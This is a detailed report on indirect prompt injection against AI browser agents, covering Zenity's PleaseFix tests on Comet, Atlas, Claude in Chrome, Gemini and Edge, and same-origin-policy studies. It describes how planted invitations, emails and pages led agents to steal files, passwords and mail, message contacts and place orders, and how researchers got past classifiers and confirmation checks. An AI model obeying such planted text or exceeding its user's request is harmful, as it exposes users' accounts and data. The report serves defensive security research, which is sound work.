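# How AI agents are hijacked through browsers, tools and other agents: cases and defences

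## How an agent can be made to act for an attacker

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing actions and reading their results until a task is done. People and companies use agents to answer email, fill in web forms, write software and make payments, and often let the agents use their owners' logins. Hijacking an agent means making it take actions that serve an attacker and that its user did not ask for. An attacker may be able to do this just by putting instructions in something the agent will read while working for someone else, such as an email or a product review. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and it often doesn't require stealing a password or breaking into a computer.

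The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) gives a broader working description than the one above of an agent, as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. The loop matters here because it explains how a stranger's text comes to influence an action.

### The agent loop

Most web agents follow a pattern that Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) set out in *Position*. The program around the model records what is on the current page and gives the model this observation, the user's goal and the history of the task so far. The model writes the next action, and the program carries it out. The program then adds the observation and the action to the history and starts the loop again. The model only produces text; a click or a payment happens because the program acts on that text. Because the model receives the history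 at each step, a sentence the agent read on its third step can still influence what it does on its tenth.

A tool is a function that the agent can call, such as reading mail, running code or making a payment. Each tool gives the agent another action to take and more to read, and a browser adds a great deal of both. A browser agent reads web pages, clicks, types and navigates, often inside the user's logged-in accounts. Piet and colleagues point out that a single shop page may combine the seller's listing, customers' reviews, advertisements and automatic recommendations. Pages can also contain elements that human visitors do not see. An attacker can add content to such a page without compromising the shop. The agent cannot just skip what strangers wrote, because a user who asks it to compare reviews needs it to read them.

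Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for discovering and calling tools run by others. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) worries that MCP encourages users to mix tools from different sources, when no vendor can protect a combination the user put together.

An attacker's text can also reach an agent through other agents. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents and decides the next step from their reports. If one of those agents has read an attacker's page, its report may pass the attacker's wording to the orchestrator, which has more power to act on it. The text can also persist in an agent's long-term memory. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a document retrieved during a routine search can alter that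 memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later.

### Instructions and data in one sequence of text

Software combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever the agent has read into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The language model uses this sequence to predict its output one token at a time. Developers insert markers to show where the user's request ends and a web page begins, and they train models to give the user's request priority. But the markers are also tokens, and their effect depends on what the model has learned. Nothing in the model guarantees that it will follow the user's instructions over instructions in the web page. Developers cannot simply remove the tendency to follow instructions in ordinary language, because it makes the models useful.

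*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of the problem. Earlier work had mostly assumed an attacker who types to the model directly. Greshake and colleagues showed that an attacker could instead leave text on a public page for a search to retrieve, send it by email, or persuade a user to paste it into a chat. The attacker could also hide the text in an image, or plant a short instruction that leads the model to fetch a longer one. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion engines and on applications they had built for the purpose. In Microsoft's Edge browser, text on a page could steer the Bing Chat sidebar even when the text was invisible to the user.

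These were researchers' demonstrations, with no victims, on products that have since changed a great deal, so they are poor evidence of how easily a 2026 model can be hijacked. The researchers' description of the attack route has held up better, as has their observation that an attacker might not need to script every step, since a model given only a goal could work out some of the details itself.

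Prompt injection is easy to confuse with jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into producing something its developer forbids. Indirect prompt injection harms the user. Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, complains that developers who mistake it for jailbreaking dismiss it as an embarrassment for the model's vendor.

He named it after SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack on databases. SQL is a language that programs use to query databases. On a badly built website, text that a visitor types into a form becomes part of the query, and the database runs it as a command. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which they fix the structure of the query and the visitor's text only fills a slot, where the database engine cannot interpret it as a command.

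In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two attacks misleads people who know how SQL injection was fixed. David C accepts that they look alike. A job applicant might hide text in a CV that leads an automated recruiting system to approve the application, so that data works as an instruction, as it does in SQL injection. But a language model has no protected slot for data, because it only predicts the next token. Prompt injection may therefore never have a fix as complete as parameterised queries, and a security team that expects one will design the wrong system. Blocking known attack phrases is also a weak defence, because there are endless ways to reword them.

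This argument is based on how the models work, and it does not establish how rare successful attacks might become. David C accepts that marking data and training models can make attacks harder. He advises reducing the likelihood and impact of attacks, and considering whether a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk should use a language model.

### The confused deputy

David C prefers an older comparison, the confused deputy, which is a program with legitimate authority that is tricked into using it for someone who lacks it. The name comes from programmer Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a mishap at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write in its own directory to store usage statistics. It also let users name a file for debugging output.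 The company's billing records were in the same directory. When a user gave the name of the billing file, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did. Hardy attributed the fault to the compiler acting on both its own permission and the user's, with no way to keep them apart. He proposed using capabilities, objects that both identify a file and authorise writing to it. The compiler would use its own capability to write the statistics and one supplied by the user to write the debugging output, so the user could not make it write to a file that the user had no right to change.

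An agent is in a similar position when it holds a user's logins and reads a stranger's text, but it is harder to repair. Hardy's compiler went wrong at an identifiable operation, when it opened a file, whereas an agent chooses every action from text of mixed origin. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable". A designer has to assume the worst case, in which an attacker who can get text in front of the agent has direct access to all its tools. David C also cites a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose text it processes. An agent reading mail from strangers would then have only the privileges one would give to strangers.

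Browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which stops a script on one website from reading or controlling another. *Same-origin policy* on web.dev defines an origin as the combination of protocol, host and port. A browser agent can work across sites as its user would, and researchers have tested how much of the separation remains.

### Three conditions for data theft

Attackers often aim to steal data, and Willison identifies three conditions that together make this possible: the agent has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and has some way to send data out. The third is easy to overlook because data can be sent in the URL of a web request, an image, or a link that the user clicks. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found such leaks between 2023 and 2025, and notes that vendors usually fixed them by blocking the route used to send data out,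 so the model could still follow an attacker's instructions.

Suppose a user has an assistant with access to a mailbox, a calendar and the web, and asks it each morning to summarise new mail and enter any appointments. A stranger sends an email with instructions to find a confidential contract and pass it on. When the assistant calls its mail tool, the stranger's text enters the history next to the user's request. If the model follows the instructions, its next call searches the mailbox and another sends the contract out by email, in a calendar invitation to an outside address, or in a web request. The user has allowed all these functions. Chu describes such harm as arising from the composition of authorised actions, and it is difficult to catch by checking the actions one at a time.

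If the assistant has no private data, because its mailbox and calendar are empty and its browser has no logins, the stranger can't get the contract. But the assistant can still receive the stranger's instructions, which could lead it to send spam, submit forms on websites or give its user a slanted account of what it read. It could also leak anything confidential in the user's own request.

Removing untrusted content protects the assistant more, if it is possible. The assistant would read mail only from approved senders, stay off the open web and ignore invitations from outsiders, because an invitation is also text from a stranger. An attacker would then have to go through an approved sender, perhaps with a stolen account or a forwarded message. But the assistant could no longer summarise mail from people the user does not yet know, which was part of its job.

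An assistant that is blocked from sending data out can still read everything, but it cannot write to outside addresses, invite outsiders, request web addresses it has composed itself, or show its user links or images that could carry data. An attacker then cannot get the contract out of the mailbox, but may still get the assistant to delete messages, cancel a meeting, or add an appointment with a false phone number for the user to call. Willison's conditions do not cover these attacks, because they do not send data out.

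Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) closes part of that gap. Without human approval or another reliable check, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session: processing untrustworthy inputs, access to sensitive systems or private data, and the ability to change state or communicate externally. The assistant that cannot send data out would therefore also need approval before it cancelled a meeting. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, welcomed the wider third property but objected that untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, answered that the rule counts any system that matters to the user's security as sensitive, so an agent without access to sensitive systems could act only in isolation from them. Meta nonetheless changed its label for the permitted pairs from "safe"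 to "lower risk". The new label seems more accurate, since Meta warns that users may approve requests blindly and that the rule does not prevent misinformation in an agent's answer.

### Taking over actions and corrupting values

The stolen contract and the false telephone number are different kinds of attack. The user never asked the assistant to send the contract anywhere, so the attacker has taken control of its actions. The user did ask for appointments, so if the assistant enters a real one with the wrong number, it has taken the right action with false data.

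Piet and colleagues distinguish between control-flow hijacking and outcome manipulation. In control-flow hijacking, the attacker makes the agent take steps that its task doesn't require. They imagine an agent that has only to summarise product reviews, but reads an instruction in one of them and adds an item to the shopping basket. In outcome manipulation, the agent carries out the same kind of task but the attacker changes the result. In their example, a user wants a watch from a well-known brand, and a dishonest seller's text leads the agent to buy a copy from a less reputable one. They compare control-flow hijacking to an attacker running arbitrary code, and outcome manipulation to an attacker altering a variable in a program whose steps stay the same.

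A system that fixes its list of actions before reading any untrusted text can prevent a purchase the user didn't request, but it may still fill in the wrong seller or amount. Corrupting a value is in principle a more limited attack than adding an action, but changing the account number in a payment may be all the attacker wants.

Piet and colleagues distinguish attacks on an agent from ordinary deception. If a user sets a $200 limit for headphones and instructions in a review get the agent to buy a $2,000 pair, the researchers count that as an attack. They don't count false praise for the second-best pair within the budget, because it could mislead a human shopper too.

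### What an attack success rate measures

Researchers usually measure an agent's vulnerability by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal. The rate depends on the test. AgentDojo, a widely used set of tests for agents with tools, has 97 tasks and 629 security cases, according to *IPI-proxy* (Chen, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026). If each case ran once, a rate of 5% would mean about 31 successful attacks on one model with one set of tools and one collection of attack texts. Another test may count success differently, for instance by including cases where the agent starts following the attacker's instructions but never finishes.

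The attack success rate does not measure how often real users are attacked, and it counts a leaked password the same as an unwanted calendar entry unless testers separate them. An agent that refused every task would score zero, the best possible result, so testers should also report how much ordinary work the agent still completes.

Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. If each attempt has a 5% chance of working and the attempts are independent, 20 attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are seldom independent, since the same text may fail repeatedly for the same reason, but this is roughly why Willison calls stopping 95% of attacks a failing grade in web security.

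Attackers can also use adaptive attacks, which they revise repeatedly against the particular defence they face. These can succeed far more often than a fixed list of attack texts. Willison reports results from *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences in 2025. One of them, Spotlighting, marks untrusted text so that the model will treat it as data. The fixed attacks succeeded against it 28% of the time and the automated adaptive attacks 99% of the time.

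## Browser agents taken over through invitations, emails and web pages: the PleaseFix tests

Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security software for AI agents, got all five browser agents it tested to act for an attacker: Perplexity's Comet, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Gemini in Chrome and Microsoft's Copilot in Edge. Zenity (2026) announced the first results on 3 March 2026 under the name PleaseFix, after ClickFix, a trick in which a fake error message persuades people to paste a harmful command into their own computers. Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder and chief technology officer, and the researcher Stav Cohen presented the full set of results at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas on 5 August.

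These were demonstrations, and neither Zenity nor the press has reported a victim. There is little reason to doubt that the attacks worked, because Zenity published videos and detailed descriptions, and says Perplexity reproduced the theft of local files. But Zenity gives no success rates, so it is unclear how often they worked. The company also has a commercial interest in alarming results, and announced a $125 million funding round in the week of the talk (Zenity, 2026).

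### A calendar invitation to Comet

Like other browsers, Comet can display files stored on the user's computer, and its agent would open them if the user asked. Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes a test of whether a stranger could also make the agent open them. The researchers set up one Google account for the attacker and another for the victim, then sent the victim an invitation to a job interview.

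The invitation began with an ordinary title, names and agenda, followed by a long run of empty lines and then text meant for the agent. When the victim asked Comet to accept the meeting, Comet read the whole description, which contained a claim that the normal "Yes" button was broken and an instruction to use another one. The other button was only text, but the researchers had written it in the format in which Comet receives a page's buttons. They also imitated the format of Comet's internal reminders, which they had learned by extracting its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model.

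The false button sent Comet to the attacker's website in the background while the user's calendar stayed on the screen. The website presented the next steps as part of accepting the meeting and described them as a treasure hunt. It was partly in Hebrew and avoided words such as "password" that might set off a filter. Comet browsed the computer's folders, opened a file of dummy credentials the researchers had planted, and sent the contents to the attacker's server by including them in a web address. In one version of the test, Comet warned the user after the data had left, but it gave no warning in the version that ran fully in the background.

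Zenity calls this a zero-click attack because the user did nothing after asking Comet to accept the meeting. The user still has to make a request like this, and the attacker has to anticipate it. The researchers rewrote the invitation and tested it against many harmless requests until it worked reliably. A real attacker could do the same with a private copy of Comet and then send the victim just one invitation. Zenity notes that all this testing is noisy, which gives defenders a chance to spot the attacker.

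### Intent collision

Zenity calls the technique intent collision. The agent merges the user's real request with the attacker's instructions and carries out both as one plan. This is control-flow hijacking in the sense used above, because accepting a meeting does not require reading local files, but the attacker has made the extra steps look necessary.

If the invitation had directly told Comet to send a password file to a stranger, a model trained to put its user first, or a filter that looks for out-of-place commands, could have noticed that this had nothing to do with accepting a meeting. An instruction to accept the meeting on another page is much harder to tell from a real one, because the user has left the agent to work out the steps, and real websites sometimes send people to another page to confirm an address or fill in a form. An agent that refused all such instructions would fail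 at many ordinary tasks. Once it has followed the first one, each later step only has to look like a continuation of the one before.

Zenity's best evidence that this framing matters comes from its work on Atlas. A page that only stated the attacker's instructions worked on Comet, but Atlas identified the same approach as a hacking demonstration and stopped. Atlas went further when the researchers rebuilt the page as a newsletter sign-up with a few tasks to complete first, but they also changed the language and layout, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the framing. The explanation is plausible, though nobody has measured how much harder such text is to refuse.

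### The fixes to Comet's file access

Zenity reported the file theft to Perplexity on 22 October 2025, and Perplexity classified it as critical. On 23 January 2026 Perplexity issued a fix that stopped the agent from opening addresses with the prefix for local files, though users could still open the files themselves. Four days later Zenity confirmed that the original attack had stopped working, but found that the agent could reach the same files through the browser's page-source viewer, whose addresses have a different prefix. Perplexity issued a second fix on 11 February, and Zenity confirmed it on 13 February.

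Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, a later overview, describes another bypass, in which a suffix on the file address got it past the filter. Zenity reported this to Perplexity too but gives no date for a fix. SC Media (2026) reported from Black Hat that Perplexity had since fixed the problem of Comet accessing local files.

Zenity calls a limit like Perplexity's a hard boundary, meaning a rule enforced in code whatever the model decides. A soft boundary depends on a model or classifier judging whether an action looks wrong, which an attacker can try to influence. A hard boundary can still have gaps. Perplexity's rule seems to have recognised file addresses by how they were written, so a different spelling could get round it.

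### The unlocked password vault

The second instalment of Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* used another calendar invitation to attack 1Password, a password manager that Perplexity had integrated with Comet in September 2025. To sign in on a new device, 1Password requires both the account password and a Secret Key, a code generated on the user's own device. This protects against someone who has stolen the password, but not against an agent in a browser where the user has already signed in. In the set-up that Zenity tested, 1Password's browser extension stayed unlocked for up to eight hours by default and automatically signed the browser in to 1Password's website.

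In the simpler version of the attack, Comet opened the vault, searched for an entry, revealed the username and password and sent them to the attacker in a web address. It then reported that it had dealt with the meeting. In the more damaging version, Comet changed the password of the 1Password account itself, using the extension to fill in the current password. It then took the Secret Key from the recovery document that 1Password offers after a password change and sent the attacker everything needed to take over the account.

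Multi-factor authentication would have kept the attacker from signing in with these details, and a company's single sign-on system would have blocked the password change unless an administrator approved it. Neither would have stopped Comet from reading out individual entries.

Zenity reported the attack to Perplexity and 1Password on 3 November 2025. Three weeks later 1Password concluded that its product had no vulnerability, but on 30 January 2026 it published an advisory and new settings. These let users turn off automatic sign-in and require their approval, through a pop-up the agent cannot see, before the extension fills in a password. On 13 February Perplexity improved its detection of injected instructions, made the agent ask for confirmation more often, and let users and companies block the agent from sites they choose.

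Blocking the agent from 1Password would have prevented both versions of the attack, whatever the invitation contained, but only if someone had added 1Password to the block list. In its March press release, Zenity credited Perplexity with addressing the underlying problem before publication. That credit is too generous for this attack route, because the strongest protections were off by default, according to Zenity's own technical account. The Decoder also reported that the default configuration remained exposed.

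### WhatsApp messages from Atlas

Zenity considered Atlas the most hardened browser it tested. Atlas's agent could not open local files and had several checks on what it read and did. But the agent could still work across all the tabs where the user was signed in, which defeats the separation browsers keep between websites.

In Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas*, the attack started with a comment under a popular post on X. When a user asked Atlas to sign up for the newsletter mentioned in the thread, the comment led Atlas to the attacker's page instead. The page looked like a sign-up form but first asked the visitor to complete tasks in what it claimed was a mock-up of WhatsApp. Atlas then opened the user's real WhatsApp account and messaged every contact. The Indian Express (2026), relaying a WIRED report, adds that the message told the contacts to sign up for the same newsletter. A contact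 who gave that job to a vulnerable agent could therefore have passed the attack on, though Zenity reported no second hijacked agent.

The researchers had to defeat four checks to get this far. One was a classifier that checked for malicious pages. While building their site, the researchers noticed that Atlas was more likely to continue on a laptop than on a larger screen, and worked out that the classifier assessed only the part of the page visible at one time. They spread their text down a long page so that no screenful would trigger a block. Another classifier checked for injected instructions, but was much less sensitive to Hebrew than to English.

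Atlas also halted when it tried to go to WhatsApp, and its status ribbon turned red. The researchers first suspected that the site was banned, but Atlas would act on WhatsApp if it was already there or if it opened a WhatsApp link in a new tab. They concluded that a third classifier was checking whether the user wanted the visit, and they got past it by tying the visit more closely to the newsletter request.

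The last check was a line in Atlas's system prompt telling it to ask the user before sending a message. The researchers got past it with text that claimed WhatsApp was a test environment and gave the user's confirmation in advance. Atlas sent the messages while the ribbon was still red.

In this last check, Atlas accepted a confirmation from the same stream of text as everything else. The fairly clear remedy is to accept confirmations only by a route the attacker cannot write to, because otherwise they do not protect the user. The pop-up that 1Password added is closer to this, because the agent cannot see it.

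### The purchase that Rufus completed

The researchers tried to use the same method to buy something on Amazon with the victim's money. Atlas put a tablet in the basket and changed the delivery address to the attacker's, but always stopped at the final purchase button. After a couple of days, the researchers concluded that this was a hard boundary in Atlas's code and stopped trying to make it click the button.

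Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, can order the contents of a customer's basket. The researchers got Atlas to ask Rufus to complete the purchase, and Rufus did. They had not injected any instructions into Rufus. Like the compiler at Tymshare, Rufus was a confused deputy. It received what appeared to be a customer's request, from the customer's signed-in account, and acted as Amazon had designed it to.

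OpenAI's rule covered a button. To protect the user from the order, it would have had to treat a chat message to Rufus as a purchase. Amazon could also have asked the customer to confirm the new address and the payment through a step that an agent could not complete.

Accounts disagree about what was ordered. SC Media reported that Atlas ordered something inexpensive and got Rufus to swap it for an Xbox. Zenity says the order was for a tablet, which Rufus wrongly described as an Xbox. NDTV and The Indian Express, both relaying WIRED, also report a tablet.

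News reports also differ on how many flaws Zenity found across the five products. NDTV gives around 20 and The Indian Express over 20, while the WIRED summary reproduced in WorldPing's *OpenAI’s Browser Could Be Hijacked to Spam Your WhatsApp Contacts* gives more than a dozen. Zenity's overview groups the findings into six families of attack but gives no total. The count presumably depends on whether one treats each bypass and each affected product as a separate flaw.

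### An email to Claude in Chrome

Claude in Chrome is an extension that lets Anthropic's model operate the user's browser. One of its tools runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, on any page the agent has open. This is useful for debugging a website, but it also means that an attacker who hijacks the agent can run code on sites where the user is signed in.

Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes an email that looked like a friend's invitation to coffee. The email also contained instructions inside an image and hidden text made to look like further turns in Claude's conversation with its user. When the user asked Claude to summarise recent emails, Claude treated the planted turns as genuine requests and used its JavaScript tool.

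Claude refused to run openly suspicious code, such as code that sent requests to other addresses. The researchers therefore published their own software package and had Claude load it for a harmless-looking purpose, generating a random identifier. The package returned an identifier but also ran the attacker's code. That code needed no further decisions from Claude, so training Claude to refuse harmful steps could no longer help.

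This code used the user's logins to copy the Gmail inbox to the attacker's server. It also gave the attacker's account permission to edit every file in the user's Google Drive, and the attacker would have kept that access even if the user changed their password. The researchers then took over the user's accounts on Slack, X and Claude.ai by requesting sign-in codes or password resets and reading the codes as they arrived in the inbox. A second copy of Claude, on the attacker's side, filled in the Slack sign-in form.

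Zenity reports that the attack also worked in the extension's mode where Claude asks before acting. The JavaScript tool ran without needing approval for the site. To reach Google Drive, however, the attack got Claude to add Drive to its plan, which the user had to approve. This part was not strictly zero-click, although the user would have had little reason to object to a plan for reading emails and helping with Drive.

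Zenity first reported the problem to Anthropic on 27 December 2025 and sent a second report, on the account takeovers, on 12 January 2026. HackerOne, the company that handles such reports for Anthropic, closed the second report the next day as a duplicate, and Anthropic later ruled it ineligible for its disclosure programme. On 27 January Anthropic closed the first report as "informative", a label for useful reports that do not call for an immediate fix. In August Zenity said the risks remained, and SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* also described the findings as unpatched.

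### Local programs and false browsing histories

Zenity has published less detail on Gemini and Edge. Some of its attacks on them used localhost, the address through which a computer reaches programs running on itself. Developers often run databases and other tools there and trust whatever connects from the same machine. Gemini and Edge had blocks meant to keep their agents away from localhost, but the researchers got past both. They used Gemini to take control of the computer through a Jupyter notebook, a program for running code from a browser, and used Edge to corrupt a database through the database's administration page. Comet had no such block, and the researchers took control of the computer through software for running language models locally.

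SC Media's report is more favourable to Gemini. It says the researchers had trouble getting Gemini to open a malicious address, succeeding only by having it assemble the address from pieces, and could not get it to interfere with the user's local files. The finding about local files is hard to reconcile with control of the whole computer, unless it refers only to opening files directly in the browser.

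Other attacks planted false entries in the browser's history when the user or the agent clicked once on a page that the attacker controlled. The agent later treated the entries as facts about its user, and they stayed until the user cleared the history. Zenity reports that planted entries led Gemini to delete live servers in the user's Amazon cloud account, Edge to leak the user's browsing history, and Atlas to give the attacker access to a private code repository on GitHub.

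### What the vendors fixed

According to SC Media, Google was the only one of the five companies to patch everything Zenity reported to it, and it paid the researchers $1,000. The others told Zenity that they could not reproduce some flaws, had seen them before or did not think them worth fixing. CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers* reports that some companies said the behaviour was intended.

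In the talk abstract *PleaseFix*, Bargury (2026) partly agrees with them, describing the access that these browsers give their agents as "design choices, not vulnerabilities". A company can therefore accept that an attack works and still not treat it as a bug. Bargury also credits some vendors with hard limits that made the researchers' work difficult.

| Product | What the agent could reach | What Zenity showed | What the vendor fixed | What the vendor declined or left open |
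|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Comet | Signed-in sites, local files, programs on localhost, an unlocked 1Password vault | Theft of files and passwords; takeover of the vault; control of the computer | Blocked local files in code, with a second fix after a bypass; added detection and confirmations | No refusal reported; barring the agent from sensitive sites is left to users |
| ChatGPT Atlas | Signed-in sites in all tabs, browser history | Messages to all WhatsApp contacts; an Amazon order through Rufus; access to a private GitHub repository | OpenAI reports an update; Zenity disputes that a patch exists | No specific refusal reported |
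| Claude in Chrome | Signed-in sites, with JavaScript on any open page | Theft of Gmail; sharing of Google Drive; takeover of Slack, X and Claude.ai accounts | No fix reported | Closed one report as informative and ruled the other ineligible |
| Gemini in Chrome | Signed-in sites, browser history, localhost after a bypass | Control of the computer; deletion of cloud servers | Everything reported, according to SC Media | Nothing reported |
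| Copilot in Edge | Browser history, localhost after a bypass | Corruption of a database; leak of browsing history | No specific fix reported | No specific refusal reported |

OpenAI received Zenity's report on Atlas on 11 January 2026 and acknowledged it on 17 February, accepting that prompt injection posed "meaningful risks". In August an OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED, as relayed by The Indian Express, that the company had deployed an update earlier in the year "to address the issue". The spokesperson said the stronger protections also covered browsing in the new ChatGPT app. Zenity Labs wrote the same week that there was no patch, because such an agent is meant to read content and act on it. Both could be right if the update made these attacks harder without changing the design. Neither company has reported repeating the original attacks after the update, so it is unclear whether they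 would still have worked.

OpenAI launched Atlas on 21 October 2025, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT Atlas browser raises security concerns*. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the browser on 9 August, four days after the Black Hat talk. Those dates are less than ten months apart, although SC Media reported that Atlas lasted 20 months. Neither OpenAI nor Zenity attributed the retirement to these findings. The replacements are a ChatGPT extension for Chrome and a desktop app with more advanced browsing, so OpenAI still offers an agent that can act in a user's browser.

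## Why a browser agent weakens the separation between websites

In Zenity's test, a comment on X led ChatGPT Atlas to message a user's WhatsApp contacts, so text on one website caused an action in an account on another. The same-origin policy would have stopped a script, a program that a web page runs in the visitor's browser, from doing this. The policy lets a user keep a bank's website and a dishonest one open side by side without the dishonest site's scripts reading the bank's page.

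The policy does not restrict the user, who can copy an account number from one tab and paste it into another. A browser agent often has the same freedom, so it can carry information between sites even when nobody has decided that it should.

### What seven browser agents could read and do

In late January and early February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested how seven products handled this separation (*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, 2026). Both are computer scientists at the University of Washington, and neither sells a defence, but gifts from Microsoft, whose Copilot they tested, partly funded the work.

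The researchers wrote harmless pages about a person called Alice and put a different animal on each. One page mentioned cats and contained a frame, which displayed a separate web page that mentioned horses. If an agent included horses when asked what Alice liked, it had read the frame. The researchers recorded a "yes" if an agent did something even once, and a "no" only after repeating the request at least three times in new chats.

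| Product | Reads a frame from another site | Reads another site's tab | Types into a page when the user asks | Uses past chats in other tabs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Only through chat memory | After permission to switch to Agent Mode | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes, in its Auto Browse mode | Yes |
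| Claude in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Copilot in Edge | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | Yes |

The vendors had not settled on a common rule. Copilot read every open tab without asking but seemed not to detect frames, while Comet read frames from other sites but did not read other tabs without asking. All the agents received pages as they appeared to the signed-in user. Claude and Atlas's Agent Mode could also read a password that the page displayed as dots, and Claude could run JavaScript inside a frame from another site.

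A "no" in these results can mean that the model never received the frame or that it refused to use it, and the researchers could not always tell which. Firefox sends the model only the text of the outer page, and only when the user clicks a button to summarise it, so no wording can make the model read a frame. Atlas's ordinary mode sometimes included frames in early tests and later stopped, which suggests that the model still received them but refused to use them. Better wording might overcome such a refusal. The results also go out of date quickly. Copilot could not act on pages in February, but by August Zenity had used it to corrupt a database.

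### Moving one page's content into another

Roesner and Kohlbrenner then tried to steal data across sites with Atlas in Agent Mode. They put a page from one domain in a frame on a page from another, and asked Atlas to summarise what it saw. The outer page contained instructions to include the frame in the summary and enter the summary in a form that submitted automatically. Atlas followed them, and the server behind the outer page received content from the framed page that a script on the outer page could not have read.

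The researchers also got the reverse attack to work, with the frame stealing from the page around it. This version is more worrying because an advertisement in a frame could take the text of an email displayed next to it. Theft by the outer page is harder on the real web, since many sensitive sites block other pages from framing them and browsers often withhold the user's login from framed sites.

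Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that, in products like these, the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. The browser enforces the policy on scripts through code, so an attacker gains nothing by rewording a request. The agent has already read both pages and can write to either, so their separation depends on the model not following the attacker's text, and whether it does can change with the wording. The conclusion applies to agents that can both read another site and send information out. Firefox's AI Mode can't act on the web, though a page might still get it to produce a false summary.

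OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. That is accurate, since the researchers used a simplified injection and did not try to write a sophisticated one. But it is a weaker reason to dismiss the finding, because Zenity got Atlas to act on other sites with a more elaborate text. Gemini, Claude and Comet had the abilities the attack needs but refused the researchers' simple page instructions. According to a University of Washington news release, Perplexity also declined the report, while Google, Microsoft and Brave discussed the findings with the researchers.

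*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later measured how often such leaks succeed. In its tests, a user gave an agent a task on a page with private information, such as an airline account, and then a task on a page where an attacker had planted instructions. Most of the pages were imitations, so no real data was at risk. A leak counted only if the agent wrote the exact private data the attacker wanted into the second page.

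In their tests, Atlas leaked data in 99 of 150 runs in total, including 29 of 30 on imitation Google Forms and 12 of 30 on imitation GitHub pages. An attacker controls a whole form but only a post or comment on GitHub, which may explain the difference. Comet leaked data with each of the three models they tried. The researchers could automate the test on BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, and ran it 100 times for each pair of sites. With GPT-5.4, BrowserOS leaked airline data to a Reddit page in 11% of runs, and in 43% after the researchers used the same model to revise the attacker's text repeatedly. These rates are high, but the user had always given the agent private data to handle just before it met the attack, so they do not measure how often an ordinary session would leak.

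### Leaks without an injected instruction

Better resistance to injection would not stop every leak. Wang and colleagues also asked BrowserOS to summarise a page containing a frame from another site and write the summary in a text box on the page. The summary included the frame's private data in every run, with no attacker involved. The user had asked for a summary of the whole page, but had not asked the agent to give one site's data to another. The researchers saw no leaks when the agent visited the two sites one after the other with no planted instructions.

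An agent's memory can also mix information from different sites. Near the end of Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests, Comet answered a question about Alice with animals from several earlier pages and conversations. A false page would have added its own animal to the list. The researchers imagine a user who visits a phishing site (a fake site built to steal logins) that imitates a bank and gives a false telephone number. The agent might recognise the site as fake at the time but later retrieve the number without the context that made it suspicious. They did not test this scenario, but they showed that some agents combine memories in the way it would require.

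### Old web attacks in a new form

*Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (January 2026), by the software security auditor Trail of Bits, describes a more general pattern. The company demonstrated attacks on several agentic browsers, which it did not name because the vendors declined to coordinate disclosure.

The company divides an agent's surroundings into four trust zones, areas between which data should not move without a check. The chat context contains the conversation and the agent's working state. Third-party servers run the language model, so data in the chat context often leaves the user's computer. Each website the user visits is a browsing origin with its own private data. The external network is the rest of the internet, including pages and documents that an attacker controls. Data can cross between these zones in four ways that Trail of Bits counts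 as violations:

- Injection brings an outsider's text into the chat context.
- Context in brings private data from the user's websites into the chat context.
- Reverse context in uses the chat context to change something on those websites or in the browser, for instance by signing the user in to an account.
- Context out sends data from the chat context to the external network, where an attacker can see it.

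An attacker can do limited harm with injection alone. For example, Trail of Bits used a document to make an agent claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. If the attacker can also make the agent send data out of the chat (context out), they can steal the conversation. If they can also make it bring data from the user's accounts into the chat (context in), they can steal that data too.

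Trail of Bits compares these attacks to two that web developers have dealt with for decades. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a script to run as part of a trusted website, usually because the site displays someone's text without making sure the browser treats it as text. The browser then gives the attacker's script the same access as the site's own scripts. In the reflected form, the script typically arrives in a link that the victim opens. In the persistent form, the attacker stores the script on the site, perhaps in a comment, and it runs for everyone who views the page.

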